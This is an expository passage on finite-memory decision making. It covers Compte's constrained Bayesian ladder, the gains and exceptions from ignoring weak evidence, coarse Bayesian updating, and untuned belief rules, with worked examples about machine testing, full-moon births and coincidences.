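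### The odds in each mental state

A constrained Bayesian treats its own mental state as a signal. It multiplies the prior odds by φ1(s)/φ2(s), which is how many times likelier that mental state is in state 1 than in state 2. Substituting the long-run probabilities gives

posterior odds = ρ × Λ × d^s

where

- d = r1/r2
- Λ = (sum of r2^k over all mental states k) / (sum of r1^k over all mental states k)

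Compte shows in Proposition 1 that if the prior is correct, no other way of turning the prior and the mental state into a belief gives higher welfare than the Bayesian rule. The proof is the same as for the full Bayesian, with the mental state in place of the signal.

For the engineer with even prior odds, d is 4/(3/7) = 9.33 and Λ is 9.39/21.31 = 0.44.

| Mental state | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
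| Probability if sound | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.1% |
| Probability if faulty | 58.0% | 24.8% | 10.6% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Odds that the machine is sound | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.44 | 4.11 | 38.4 |

With γ = 0.6, the engineer needs odds above 1.5 to run the machine, so the engineer runs it in mental states 1 and 2 and repairs it in the other three. This is the right action for 93.8% of sound machines and 93.5% of faulty ones. Welfare is 0.2 × 0.938 + 0.3 × 0.935, or about 0.47. The prior-only rule gives 0.30, and a full Bayesian with unlimited tests would get 0.50.

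The discriminatory power of the memory, d, is the factor by which one step up multiplies the odds. It equals the strength of a clear pass times the strength of a clear fail, 2.67 × 3.5. Since every processed signal has a strength of at least 1 + β, d is at least (1 + β)².

The factor of 9.33 per step is correct, even though a clear pass on its own justifies only 2.67, because the agent does not remember how it reached its mental state. If the engineer moved up to mental state 1 from 0, after a clear pass, the correct odds are 0.44 × 2.67 = 1.17. If the engineer moved down from 2, after a clear fail, they are 38.4/3.5, or about 11. For a sound machine, four in five arrivals in mental state 1 come from above, while for a faulty one most come from below. For all arrivals together, the correct odds are 4.11. An engineer who remembered coming from below would repair the machine, since 1.17 is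 less than 1.5, but the ladder does not record this.

### Why the middle of the ladder can be evidence

The other factor, Λ, is a balance correction, and it is also the likelihood ratio of mental state 0, the middle of the ladder. Being in that state can be evidence, so an agent there should not always return to its prior. In the example, the engineer is there 10.6% of the time if the machine is faulty and 4.7% of the time if it is sound, so the correct odds that it is sound are 0.44 instead of 1. The engineer spends less time in the middle when the machine is sound because sound machines produce more one-sided results than faulty ones (80% against 70%).

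More generally, the sum of r^k over the ladder is the same for r and 1/r, and it grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction. Λ is therefore below 1 when the processed signals are more one-sided in state 1, above 1 when they are more one-sided in state 2, and 1 when they are equally one-sided. The correction is larger on longer ladders. With eleven mental states and the same tests, Λ falls to 0.09, so being in mental state 0 is evidence of about 11 to 1 for a faulty machine, although the engineer is seldom in that state.

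Leaving out Λ does no harm when γ = 0.6, because the engineer repairs the machine whether the odds are 0.44 or 1. If γ falls to 0.4, the threshold is 0.67, which lies between those two odds. An engineer who leaves out Λ then runs the machine in mental state 0, when repairing it would be better, and loses about 0.007 in welfare.

### When no mental state can overturn the prior

The constrained Bayesian never does worse than the prior-only rule, but it does better only if some mental state leads it to a different action. This requires the threshold Γ to lie between the odds at the bottom and top of the ladder, which are 0.005 and 38.4 in the example. If γ is above 0.975, even the top mental state does not justify running the machine, so the engineer always repairs it and gains nothing from the tests. The same happens at γ = 0.6 if the prior probability of a sound machine is below about 4%.

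The memory can also become useless with ordinary stakes and priors if the agent moves in much the same way in both states. The table below lowers p22 while holding p11 at 0.8, γ at 0.6 and the prior odds at 1.

| p22 | d | Λ | Odds at −2 | Odds at −1 | Odds at 0 | Odds at 1 | Odds at 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.33 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 4.11 | 38.4 | 0.468 |
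| 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 0.335 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 0.300 |

The last two problems are irregular, because most processed signals point to a sound machine even when the machine is faulty. When p22 is 0.40, the constrained Bayesian still gains from the tests. In mental state 1, the correct odds that the machine is sound are 0.73, so it is probably faulty even though the agent has taken more steps up the ladder than down. If the machine were sound, the agent would most likely have reached the top. The engineer therefore runs the machine only in mental state 2.

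When p22 is 0.25, the engineer is at the top of the ladder 75% of the time with a sound machine and 67% of the time with a faulty one. Being at the top raises the odds that the machine is sound only to 1.12, so the engineer always repairs. The tests stop being useful at these stakes once p22 falls below about 0.34. Each processed signal is still evidence, and a full Bayesian could learn the machine's state from a long series of them.

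### The best reading of a poor memory

Proposition 1 implies that an agent who distorts the odds can do no better than a constrained Bayesian who has the same ladder and the correct prior. In the regular example, an agent who raises the likelihood ratio of each mental state to any power above 0.29 still acts correctly everywhere on the ladder. When priors are noisy, the formula is not always the best rule.

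In the earlier model of Compte and Postlewaite, any distortion reduces welfare. The correct action is worth 1, but each action has a random cost that the agent learns just before choosing, so even a small error in the belief leads to the wrong choice at some costs. Suppose each cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent is in mental state 0 of the regular example, where the correct probability of a sound machine is 0.31. The constrained Bayesian gets 0.23 on average. An agent who treats mental state 0 as uninformative assigns probability one half to a sound machine, always takes the cheaper action, and gets 0.17 on average.

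The proposition takes the ladder as given, so a different memory of the same size could do better. With tests that are right 70% of the time, the five-state ladder has an error rate of about 12%, when 3.3% is possible, because in the long run the agent is at one end or the other only 60% of the time. In the regular example, the best five-state memory that moves only on clear results has welfare close to 0.494, compared with the ladder's 0.468.

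Adding mental states to the ladder does not always help much. Hellman notes that if signals move the agent in the same direction in both states of the world, the error does not vanish as the ladder grows. In the problem with p22 = 0.40, welfare is 0.335 with five mental states and would be only 0.35 with an unlimited number, because the agent stays near the top of the ladder whether the machine is sound or faulty.

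Hellman's remedy is to process signals in blocks. The engineer could take the clear results in pairs, step up if both are passes, step down if the first is a fail, and otherwise stay put. With a sound machine, the engineer steps up after 64% of pairs and down after 20%. With a faulty one, the figures are 36% and 40%, so the drift is in the right direction in both states. Five steps of this kind give welfare of about 0.39. Remembering the results within the current pair brings the total to fifteen memory positions in Hellman's construction, but a plain ladder with fifteen positions would give only 0.35.

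In *Bins*, Whitmeyer (2026) studies which records of a limited size are worth keeping. An agent sorts its possible Bayesian posteriors into at most k bins and remembers only the bin, which it represents by the average of the posteriors in it. A record is worth keeping if no other record with k bins does at least as well in every decision problem and better in some. If there are two states and the posteriors vary continuously, the records worth keeping are those that divide the range of probabilities into exactly k intervals. With more states, the agent must form the bins in stages, first separating beliefs into broad groups with straight boundaries and then subdividing those groups in the same way.

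The ladder does not sort histories into intervals of the full Bayesian's odds. After three clear passes and then three clear fails, the engineer goes from 0 to the top and then down to −1. If the three fails come first, the engineer ends at 1. A full Bayesian would have the same odds in both cases. Some other five-bin record would therefore be at least as useful in every decision problem and more useful in some.

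Whitmeyer's agent, however, has the full Bayesian posterior when it does the sorting. If the engineer had it too, two bins would be enough to lose nothing, one for odds above 1.5 and one for odds below. The ladder's loss comes from having to discard information after every signal, before the agent can tell whether it will matter.

### Rounding the Bayesian answer

An agent could also simplify its beliefs by rounding them. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, divides the set of possible beliefs into cells and gives each cell one representative belief from inside it. Each cell is convex, so it contains every belief between any two of its members. The prior is one of the representatives. After a signal, the agent works out which cell contains the Bayesian posterior and adopts that cell's representative. In one of Jakobsen's interpretations, the agent considers only a few theories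 and has a standard of proof for switching between them.

Jakobsen shows that an agent updates in this way exactly when its beliefs meet three conditions:

- Only the relative probabilities of the signal in the different states affect the belief.
- If two signals lead to the same belief, learning that one or the other arrived also leads to that belief.
- If the Bayesian posterior is one of the representative beliefs, the agent adopts it.

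Bayes' rule satisfies all three conditions and their converses. One converse is that two signals lead to the same belief only if they have the same relative probabilities. Under mild assumptions, an agent who meets the three conditions and any one of the converses is fully Bayesian.

Jakobsen points out that Wilson's best memory rule has this form. Compte's ladder narrowly does not. An engineer who gets a clear pass in mental state 0 and one who gets a clear fail in mental state 1 both have Bayesian odds of 1.17 before they move. Jakobsen's agent would hold the same belief in both cases, but the first engineer moves up and ends with odds of 4.11, while the second moves down and ends with 0.44.

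The timing of rounding also matters. Suppose the engineer's cells are the probabilities below 1/4, from 1/4 to 3/4, and above 3/4, with representatives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Starting from 0.5, the engineer runs two tests that are each right 70% of the time. If the engineer combines both results before rounding, two passes give a Bayesian posterior of 0.84, which rounds to 0.9. The engineer then runs the machine exactly when a full Bayesian would, and welfare is 0.371. If the engineer rounds after each test, a first pass gives 0.7, which rounds back to 0.5. The same happens after every later test, so the engineer never learns anything and welfare stays at 0.30. An agent on Compte's ladder cannot get stuck in the middle, because every processed signal moves it a full step.

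Jakobsen's agent can do worse even than a constrained Bayesian with the same cells, because a representative belief need not be the average of the Bayesian posteriors in its cell. As a result, a finer division of beliefs can lower welfare. In one of Jakobsen's examples, state 1 has prior probability 0.8, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 for naming the true state. Evidence moves the Bayesian posterior for state 1 to 2/3 with probability 3/5 and to 1 otherwise. One agent keeps its belief at 0.8 unless the evidence rules out state 1, so it always names state 1 and is right 80% of the time. A second agent has an extra cell for posteriors between 0 and 3/4, with a representative belief of 1/3. When the posterior is 2/3, this agent adopts 1/3 and names state 2, so it is right only 60% of the time overall.

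If the extra cell's representative were its average posterior, here 2/3, the second agent would also name state 1 and lose nothing. A constrained Bayesian's beliefs are averages of this kind, so splitting one of its cells cannot lower its welfare. For Jakobsen's agent, a finer division is guaranteed to do no harm in every decision problem and after every signal only if the agent becomes exactly Bayesian wherever it gains a new belief.

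## When does ignoring weak evidence raise welfare?

A full Bayesian never gains by ignoring a free signal. A weak signal multiplies the odds by a number close to 1, and if that is too little to justify a different action, the agent acts as before. But an agent with a small memory often does better by ignoring weak signals. The engineer with the five-state ladder and the four-result test has welfare of 0.468 when only clear passes and clear fails count. If the engineer also moved a step after every marginal result, they would step up after 67% of processed results instead of 80% when the machine is sound, and step down after 62% instead of 70% when it is faulty. Welfare would fall to 0.409, even if the engineer drew the correct posterior from every mental state.

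### What a weak signal does to a small memory

An agent on the ladder can respond to a signal only by moving a full step or staying put. If the engineer processes every result, the odds that the machine is sound are 2.6 in mental state 1 and 0.80 in mental state 0. A marginal fail in mental state 1 should lower the odds only to about 2.2, which is still above the threshold of 1.5 for running the machine. Instead, the engineer drops to mental state 0 and repairs it. Compte's main intuition for censoring is that the posteriors in neighbouring mental states are far apart, so a weak signal changes the agent's belief more than it should.

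The step also overwrites the engineer's earlier memory. Once in mental state 0, the engineer cannot tell whether a clear fail or a marginal one led there, and so must treat both the same way. The marginal results point to the true state only 54% of the time. The closer a signal's likelihood ratio is to 1, the closer the moves it causes are to random noise.

### An example with three mental states

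Compte and Postlewaite work through a case with two equally likely states of the world and three mental states, which are ordered, with a neutral one in the middle. A signal is a number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x in state 1 and 2(1 − x) in state 2. Its likelihood ratio is therefore x/(1 − x), and signals above one half favour state 1.

In state 1, three quarters of the signals favour state 1. In the long run, each mental state is then three times as likely as the one below it, so the agent is at the wrong end with probability 1/13, in neutral with probability 3/13 and at the right end with probability 9/13. State 2 is the mirror image. An agent at either end should therefore assign probability 9/10 to the state that this end favours.

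Now suppose the agent ignores every signal with a strength below 2. These are the signals between 1/3 and 2/3, which make up a third of the total. In state 1, they would have moved the agent in the right direction only seven times for every five in the wrong one. Of all signals, 5/9 are now processed and point the right way, while 1/9 are processed and point the wrong way, a ratio of five to one. The long-run probabilities become 1/31, 5/31 and 25/31, so the agent is at the right end more often. That end is also more reliable, because the posterior at either end rises from 9/10 to 25/26.

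In Compte and Postlewaite's model, where action costs are random and uniform between 0 and 1, ignoring signals with a strength below 2 raises the three-state agent's welfare from 0.347 to 0.414. For comparison, welfare is 0.167 for an agent who relies only on the prior and 0.5 for a full Bayesian with unlimited signals.

### The cost when signals are few

If signals never run out, a higher threshold is always better in this example. With a threshold of 1 + β, processed signals are right 3 + 2β times as often as they are wrong, and this ratio has no upper limit. But the agent processes only a share 2/(2 + β) of the signals, so it waits longer for each one.

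To include this drawback, Compte and Postlewaite assume that the agent has a fixed chance of having to decide after each signal. They plot welfare against β for agents who expect two signals and for agents who expect five. Their formulas give the following values.

| Ignore signals with a strength below | Two signals expected | Five signals expected | Endless signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process everything) | 0.295 | 0.321 | 0.347 |
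| 2 | 0.320 | 0.364 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.371 | 0.442 |
| 9 | 0.262 | 0.330 | 0.481 |

With a threshold of 9, only one signal in five counts. An agent who expects two signals then has a two in three chance of having to decide before leaving the neutral state, and would do better to process every signal. The best threshold is about 2.2 for this agent and about 3 for one who expects five signals.

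Moderate censoring helps even an agent that expects only two signals. With a threshold of 2, the agent is in the neutral state 27% of the time instead of 15%, but its posterior in either end state is 0.875 instead of 0.81. Neutral is also the right state for an agent that has seen only weak evidence.

### How general the gain is

Compte and Postlewaite go on to argue that slight censoring improves nearly every small memory. Their Proposition 2 covers any memory in which a move depends only on the current mental state and on which state of the world the signal favours. The agent must not be able to get trapped in some of the mental states, and it must act optimally given the mental state it is in. The proposition states that for every β up to some positive limit,

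gain from censoring ≥ a × β × q × (W − W₀)

Here a is a positive constant, q is the probability of the least likely mental state, W is welfare without censoring, and W₀ is welfare under the prior-only rule. If the memory was useful to begin with and the agent reaches every mental state with positive probability, the gain is positive, however many signals the agent expects.

In the proof, an agent has two copies of the memory, one that responds to every signal and one that responds only to the stronger signals. Consulting both is at least as good as consulting either alone, so we can compare the copies by how much the agent would lose without each one.

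- Suppose the agent gives up the censored copy. Weak signals arrive with a probability roughly proportional to β, and some of them have pushed the remaining copy into a mental state with a very different posterior. The loss is therefore proportional to β.
- Suppose the agent gives up the uncensored copy. Compte and Postlewaite reason that this copy adds only weak signals, so it hardly changes the posterior. The loss from a small error in a belief is proportional to the square of the error, which makes the loss at most of the order of (β ln β)².

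When β is small, β² is much smaller than β, so the censored copy is the better one to keep. The logarithm accounts for long sequences of signals, in which only the most recent signals have much influence on where the memory is.

Their Proposition 3 extends the claim to memories that register signal strength, for example by sorting signals into weak and strong and moving differently after each. Censoring the weakest signals still raises welfare if those signals would have caused a move in at least one mental state. The guaranteed gain is now proportional to β, q and the square of the smallest difference between the posteriors in any two mental states, so it is zero if two mental states have the same posterior.

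Registering signal strength does not always improve a memory. *Mental Processes and Decision Making* (Compte and Postlewaite 2012), an earlier draft of the same work, compares the three-state ladder with a three-state memory in which a strong signal never leaves the agent in neutral. In one comparison, mild signals have a likelihood ratio of 2, one signal in ten is strong, and the agent expects ten signals. The memory that registers strength does better than the ladder if strong signals are much stronger than mild ones, but worse if they are only a little stronger. In another comparison, mild and strong signals have likelihood ratios of 2 and 8, and the agent expects fewer than two signals. The memory that registers strength then does better when strong signals are rare and worse when they are common.

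The designs of Hellman and Cover and of Wilson also favour strong signals, as do agents with other kinds of limited capacity. Leung (2020), in *Limited cognitive ability and selective information processing*, studies an agent that can process only some of the signals it receives and must accept or ignore each one as it arrives. The agent chooses the strong ones. Jehiel and Steiner cite Wilson, Leung, and Compte and Postlewaite for the result that ignoring weak news can be the best use of limited capacity.

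Compte and Postlewaite argue that it is generally hard to tell how to change a memory so that it works better across many problems, but that slight censoring is a change in the right direction. They show that for any finite collection of problems, some small threshold works. Their draft warns that for larger collections, every positive threshold may be too high for some problem, and the best threshold on average could even be zero.

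### What slight censoring does to the odds

Compte also studies censoring in the model with fixed stakes and a ladder of any length. Signals never run out in this model, so censoring cannot leave the agent short of evidence. The likelihood ratio rises smoothly with the signal, and Compte compares no censoring with censoring at a very small β.

Under these conditions, the signals that the agent begins to ignore are almost equally likely in both states of the world, and half of them favour each state. To a first approximation, the probability of a step up and the probability of a step down therefore fall by the same amount, in state 1 and in state 2 alike. Compte's Proposition 3 follows from this in three steps:

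- Taking equal amounts from two unequal probabilities increases the larger one's share of what remains. If most processed signals pointed to state 1, an even larger majority now does.
- Each processed signal is stronger evidence on average, so the discriminatory power d rises, and the posteriors in different mental states move further apart.
- The more one-sided of the two states of the world becomes more one-sided at a faster rate. The balance correction Λ therefore moves further from 1, unless it was exactly 1.

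When the engineer stops processing marginal results, d rises from 3.3 to 9.3 and Λ falls from 0.80 to 0.44. These changes are in the same directions as before, although the marginal results are not especially weak. A constrained Bayesian knows both figures and can account for the greater imbalance.

### When noise helps a constrained Bayesian

Compte finds that ignoring weak evidence helps a constrained Bayesian in most problems, since its signals are then better and it reads its memory correctly. Proposition 4 shows that exceptions arise when the agent is nearly always at the same end of the ladder, whichever state is true.

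Suppose half of an engineer's results are clear and half are marginal. Of the clear results, 95% are passes if the machine is sound and 85% are passes if it is faulty. About half of the marginal results are passes in either case. The prior odds are even, and the ladder has five mental states.

| | Top state if sound | Top state if faulty | Odds at the top | Welfare, γ = 0.5 | Welfare, γ = 0.537 |
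|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result processed | 63% | 53% | 1.175 | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| Only clear results processed | 95% | 82% | 1.150 | 0.281 | 0.269 |

Without the marginal results, the engineer is at the top most of the time whether or not the machine is sound, so being there is little evidence either way. The marginal results move the engineer down in both cases, but the engineer returns to the top faster if the machine is sound. Being at the top is then slightly better evidence that the machine is sound.

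Whether censoring raises welfare depends on the stakes. If γ is 0.5, the engineer should run the machine in the top mental state under either policy, and censoring raises welfare because it puts the engineer in that state much more often when the machine is sound. If γ is 0.537, the threshold Γ is 1.16, which lies between the two odds in the table. An engineer who censors can then no longer justify running the machine in any mental state, so the tests become useless, though the loss is only about 0.002.

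Compte's proof uses the same idea. He first shows that slight censoring lowers the odds at the top if the signals are one-sided enough in both states. He then chooses stakes for which the agent was only just willing to act on those odds before censoring. With five mental states, the odds at the top fall whenever more than about 72% of processed signals point to state 1 in both states of the world, provided the share is larger in state 1.

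These exceptions contradict the earlier Proposition 2, which covers this ladder and allows for none. Random costs don't remove the conflict, since most of them could put the agent's threshold close to the odds at the top. The weak point in the earlier proof is its estimate of what the uncensored copy of the memory adds. In the three-state example with endless signals, a weak contrary signal can move the uncensored copy down from the top to neutral while the censored copy stays at the top. The next favourable signal would reunite them, so if they are still apart, the agent has probably received less favourable evidence of late than the censored copy alone would suggest. The correct odds are then about 6.4, not the 9 that the censored copy implies, and this gap does not shrink as β does. Giving up the uncensored copy can therefore lower welfare by more than the estimate allows. Ignoring weak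 evidence often raises welfare, as it does in the three-state example, but this has to be checked for each kind of problem.

### Agents who misread their memory

The most robust result is Compte's Proposition 5, which applies to every monotone rule, meaning any rule under which a higher mental state never makes the agent less confident in state 1. In every regular problem, slight censoring raises the agent's welfare as long as the rule sometimes leads it to different actions in different mental states. The agent need not be Bayesian, and it may estimate d poorly, leave out Λ or start from a noisy prior.

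The proof depends on the fact that an agent with a monotone rule, whatever its beliefs, takes action 1 at or above some cutoff mental state and action 2 below it. In a regular problem, censoring makes the processed signals more likely to point to the true state, in both states. The agent is then more likely to be at or above any given cutoff in state 1 and below it in state 2, so it takes the right action more often in both. A noisy prior only makes the cutoff vary from one occasion to the next, and since welfare rises for each cutoff, it also rises on average.

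The original engineer, with the four-result test, shows how this works for good and bad cutoffs.

| Runs the machine from mental state | Right if sound, every result | Right if sound, clear results only | Right if faulty, every result | Right if faulty, clear results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.3% | 75.1% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 93.8% | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 90.7% | 98.5% | 68.3% | 82.8% |
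| −1 | 96.9% | 99.7% | 42.4% | 58.0% |

An engineer with γ = 0.6 should run the machine in mental state 1 or higher. An engineer who runs it in state −1 or higher is much too confident that the machine is sound, but ignoring weak results reduces both kinds of mistake for this engineer too. Because ignoring them helps at every cutoff, engineers can benefit without knowing the stakes, the prior or how their memory behaves in the long run.

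The problem does need to be regular. In an irregular problem, slight censoring enlarges the misleading majority of signals, and an agent with a fixed rule may end up worse off. Proposition 5 also covers only slight censoring, because a high threshold can remove most of the evidence for one state and make a regular problem irregular.

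## What goes wrong when one rule must serve many problems?

A constrained Bayesian can interpret its memory correctly only if it knows p11 and p22, and so how often each kind of signal arrives in each state. Compte assumes that people usually understand the signal in front of them but not the process that generates the signals. They therefore cannot tune their rule to each problem, and instead use the same "untuned" rule for all of them.

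### Why a rule might be untuned

In principle, an agent could treat the process as a second unknown and learn about it and the state together. Compte thinks this is too much to expect of people. Compte and Postlewaite trace the idea of using one rule for many similar problems to a 1964 paper by the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt.

Compte also draws on a criticism of economic theory by the auction theorist Robert Wilson (not the Wilson of the finite-memory model) in his chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987). Game theorists often assume that certain facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Robert Wilson accepted this assumption for the rules of an auction, but not for one bidder's probabilities about another bidder's preferences. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano quote his conclusion in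 *Robust virtual implementation* (2013): "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." They also mention a 1988 result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, in which a seller infers bidders' preferences from their beliefs about each other and so captures the whole gain from trade. The scheme works only if the seller knows exactly which beliefs go with which preferences.

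In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Robert Wilson (2021) repeats that a practical auction design cannot depend on such knowledge. Bergemann and Morris (2005) had already responded to this criticism in *Robust Mechanism Design* by allowing for a much wider range of beliefs among the participants. Compte applies the criticism to a single decision-maker, who should not be able to fit a strategy to details that no real person could know. He therefore lets the agent adjust only two numbers, the censoring threshold and the power of its memory. The approach comes from Compte and Postlewaite's book *Ignorance and Uncertainty*, which restricts agents to simple families of strategies.

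### The untuned rule

Compte's untuned rule is

posterior odds = ρ × d^s

where s is the mental state and d is the same in every problem. A constrained Bayesian would use a different d in each problem and would also multiply by the balance correction Λ, which the untuned rule leaves out. If d is 1, the agent ignores its memory and follows the prior-only rule. The agent chooses d and the censoring threshold once, to give the highest average welfare over all its problems. Compte does not model how it finds them, but suggests evolution or learning from rewards.

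Suppose the engineer has five mental states, even prior odds, γ = 0.6 and d = 3. From bottom to top, the untuned odds that the machine is sound are 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9. The engineer runs the machine only when the odds are above 1.5, which is the case in mental states 1 and 2. In the next table, p11 stays at 0.8 while p22 falls.

| p22 | Correct odds at 1 | Correct odds at 2 | Welfare, constrained Bayesian | Welfare, untuned rule |
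|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.11 | 38.4 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 9.90 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.390 | 0.368 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 0.300 | 0.239 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.206 |

When p22 is 0.7, the untuned rule's odds that the machine is sound are 9 in the top state instead of the correct 38.4, but the engineer still takes the same actions as a constrained Bayesian. When p22 is 0.3, the untuned rule earns 0.239, less than the prior-only rule's 0.300. Seven in ten processed results from a faulty machine now suggest that it is sound, so an engineer with a faulty machine spends 83% of the time in mental state 1 or 2, and 58% in the top state. In the top state, the rule makes the engineer 90% sure that the machine is sound, but the correct odds are only about 1.3, so the constrained Bayesian always repairs.

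In this example, the untuned rule does better than the prior-only rule as long as p22 is above about 0.41. So a slight irregularity in the problem doesn't necessarily make the rule harmful.

### When any degree of trust in the memory helps

Compte's Proposition 2 gives a condition under which the untuned rule beats the prior-only rule however badly the agent has chosen d. Write d* for the discriminatory power that a constrained Bayesian would use in the problem. The condition is

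d* > Γ/(ρΛ) and d* > ρΛ/Γ

Under these inequalities, a constrained Bayesian would take action 1 in every mental state above 0 and action 2 in every mental state below 0. An agent with d above 1 can depart from its prior only towards action 1 when s is positive and only towards action 2 when s is negative. Under the condition, every such departure raises welfare.

The condition holds if the signals are informative and the memory is not too unbalanced. In the example, it requires p22 to be above about 0.59. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the untuned rule to gain, since the rule still gains when p22 is 0.5.

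Compte states the result for every positive d, but the proof needs d above 1, because an agent with a smaller d would read its memory backwards. The agent's prior is noisy in Compte's version, so even a d just above 1 sometimes changes an action. With an exact prior, a d that small may change nothing, and the untuned rule then only ties with the prior-only rule.

Outside this range of problems, the best d depends on how often the agent meets each kind of problem. Suppose p22 is 0.7 in some of the engineer's problems (the regular ones) and 0.3 in the others (the irregular ones), and the engineer cannot tell them apart. A d above 1.5 earns 0.468 in the regular problems and 0.239 in the irregular ones. With a d between 1.22 and 1.5, the engineer runs the machine only in the top mental state and earns 0.444 and 0.276 respectively. The higher d is best if more than 61% of the problems are regular,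 and the lower one is best if between 14% and 61% are. Below 14%, the engineer should ignore the memory. So even with the d that is best on average, the engineer can be worse off with the tests than without them whenever p22 is 0.3.

### Full moons and births

An agent who mostly faces regular problems has reason to censor. But in an unusual problem, the same threshold may remove nearly all the evidence for one side and so make the problem irregular.

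Compte's main example is the belief that more babies are born at full moon. Compte and Postlewaite report that nurses in maternity wards hold this belief, and cite a 1979 study by Abell and Greenspan to show that it is false. In the example, a ward averages ten births a day and can handle twelve, and three days in thirty have a full moon. In state 1, full-moon days have 20% more births than other days (11.8 versus 9.8 on average). In state 2, the moon has no effect. A nurse notices whether there is a full moon and how many births there are beyond the ward's capacity.

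| What the nurse notices | State it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Full moon, 8 births over capacity | Lunar effect | 4.42 |
| Full moon, 4 births over capacity | Lunar effect | 2.31 |
| Full moon, 2 births over capacity | Lunar effect | 1.67 |
| Full moon, 1 birth over capacity | Lunar effect | 1.41 |
| No full moon, within capacity | Lunar effect | 1.02 |
| Full moon, within capacity | No effect | 1.31 |
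| No full moon, 8 births over capacity | No effect | 1.22 |
| No full moon, 1 birth over capacity | No effect | 1.06 |

The strongest evidence in the table against a lunar effect is a full-moon day on which the ward copes, with a strength of 1.31. If β is above 0.31, the nurse ignores all the contrary evidence in the table. At the engineer's threshold of 1.5, which raised welfare in the machine problem, busy full-moon days are the only evidence in the table that the nurse counts. A day without a full moon would need at least 31 births to count against the theory.

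With this threshold and no lunar effect, the nurse processes about one day in 74, and each one moves the nurse up a step. With five mental states, the nurse reaches the top after about five months on average and never leaves it. If d is 3 and the prior odds are even, the nurse then thinks a lunar effect is nine times as likely as not. After a typical year, a full Bayesian with the same information would put the odds at about 40 to 1 against the effect. Because the nurse ends up at the top whether or not the effect exists, a constrained Bayesian with the nurse's memory would learn nothing in the long run, but would know this and keep the prior.

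A lower threshold doesn't make the problem regular.

| Weakest strength processed | Share of processed days favouring an effect, if there is one | The same share, if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everything) | 77% | 73% |
| 1.25 | 40% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

In each row, most processed days favour the same conclusion whether or not the moon has an effect. A nurse who processes every day drifts towards believing in an effect, because the many uneventful days without a full moon slightly favour it. At a threshold of 1.25, most processed days are full-moon days on which the ward copes, so the nurse would come to deny even a real effect. The direction of the bias depends on the threshold, and strong censoring favours the theory supported by the strongest evidence.

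### Coincidences between rare events

The same imbalance arises whenever someone wonders whether one rare event makes another more likely. Let r be the probability of the first event and q the probability of the second. In state 1, the second event is α times as likely when the first has occurred as when it has not. In state 2, the two are unrelated. Because q is the overall frequency in both states, the second event must have probability q/(1 + (α − 1)r) in state 1 when the first has not occurred, and α times that when it has. Seeing both events together therefore has a strength of

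α/(1 + (α − 1)r)

in favour of a connection. If r is small, this is close to α. The second event without the first counts against a connection, but only with a strength of 1 + (α − 1)r, which is close to 1. The other two combinations are also weak evidence if both events are rare.

Compte and Postlewaite give the example of a man who believes in extrasensory perception because his mother called just after he had been thinking of her. Suppose he thinks of her in 5% of hours, she calls in 2% of hours, and the theory is that thinking of her makes a call three times as likely.

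| What happens in an hour | Hours in 1,000, if there is no connection | Theory it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and call | 1 | Connection | 2.73 |
| Call without thought | 19 | No connection | 1.10 |
| Thought without call | 49 | No connection | 1.04 |
| Neither | 931 | Connection | 1.002 |

A full Bayesian who starts with even odds and sees these thousand hours ends with odds of 0.43 for a connection. After ten thousand such hours, the odds are about 1 to 4,500. With a threshold of 1.5, the man processes only the coincidence, so he takes one step towards believing in his powers every thousand hours.

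Compte and Postlewaite explain why the man's threshold does not adjust. Suppose a positive threshold is best on average across a collection of ordinary problems. Adding a problem like the man's, which the agent seldom meets, hardly changes the best threshold, so it can still exceed the strength of all the contrary evidence. The agent does worse in the rare problem but makes better decisions in the others. Compte and Postlewaite's agent still takes the best action for each mental state, so its bias appears in the theory it would say it favours. With Compte's untuned rule, the bias also affects the agent's decisions.

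### The choice of rival theory

A full Bayesian who compares the truth with any distinguishable alternative eventually learns the truth. Whether an agent with an untuned rule does so may depend on the alternative. In Compte's example, a coin lands tails 70% of the time. If the agent compares the true theory with one in which the coin lands tails 30% of the time, each tail favours the true theory with a strength of 2.33 and each head favours the false one with the same strength, so on average seven in ten tosses favour the truth.

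If a coin lands tails 70% of the time and the false theory is that it does so 80% of the time, each tail favours the false theory because tails are more likely under it. Most tosses therefore count against the truth. In the long run, an agent with five mental states who processes every toss leans towards the false theory 83% of the time.

Censoring can reverse this mistake. A tail now has a strength of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, while a head has a strength of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. At any threshold above 1.14 and up to 1.5, the agent counts only heads and always concludes that the coin lands tails 70% of the time. That is correct here, but the agent would reach the same conclusion about a coin that lands tails 80% of the time.

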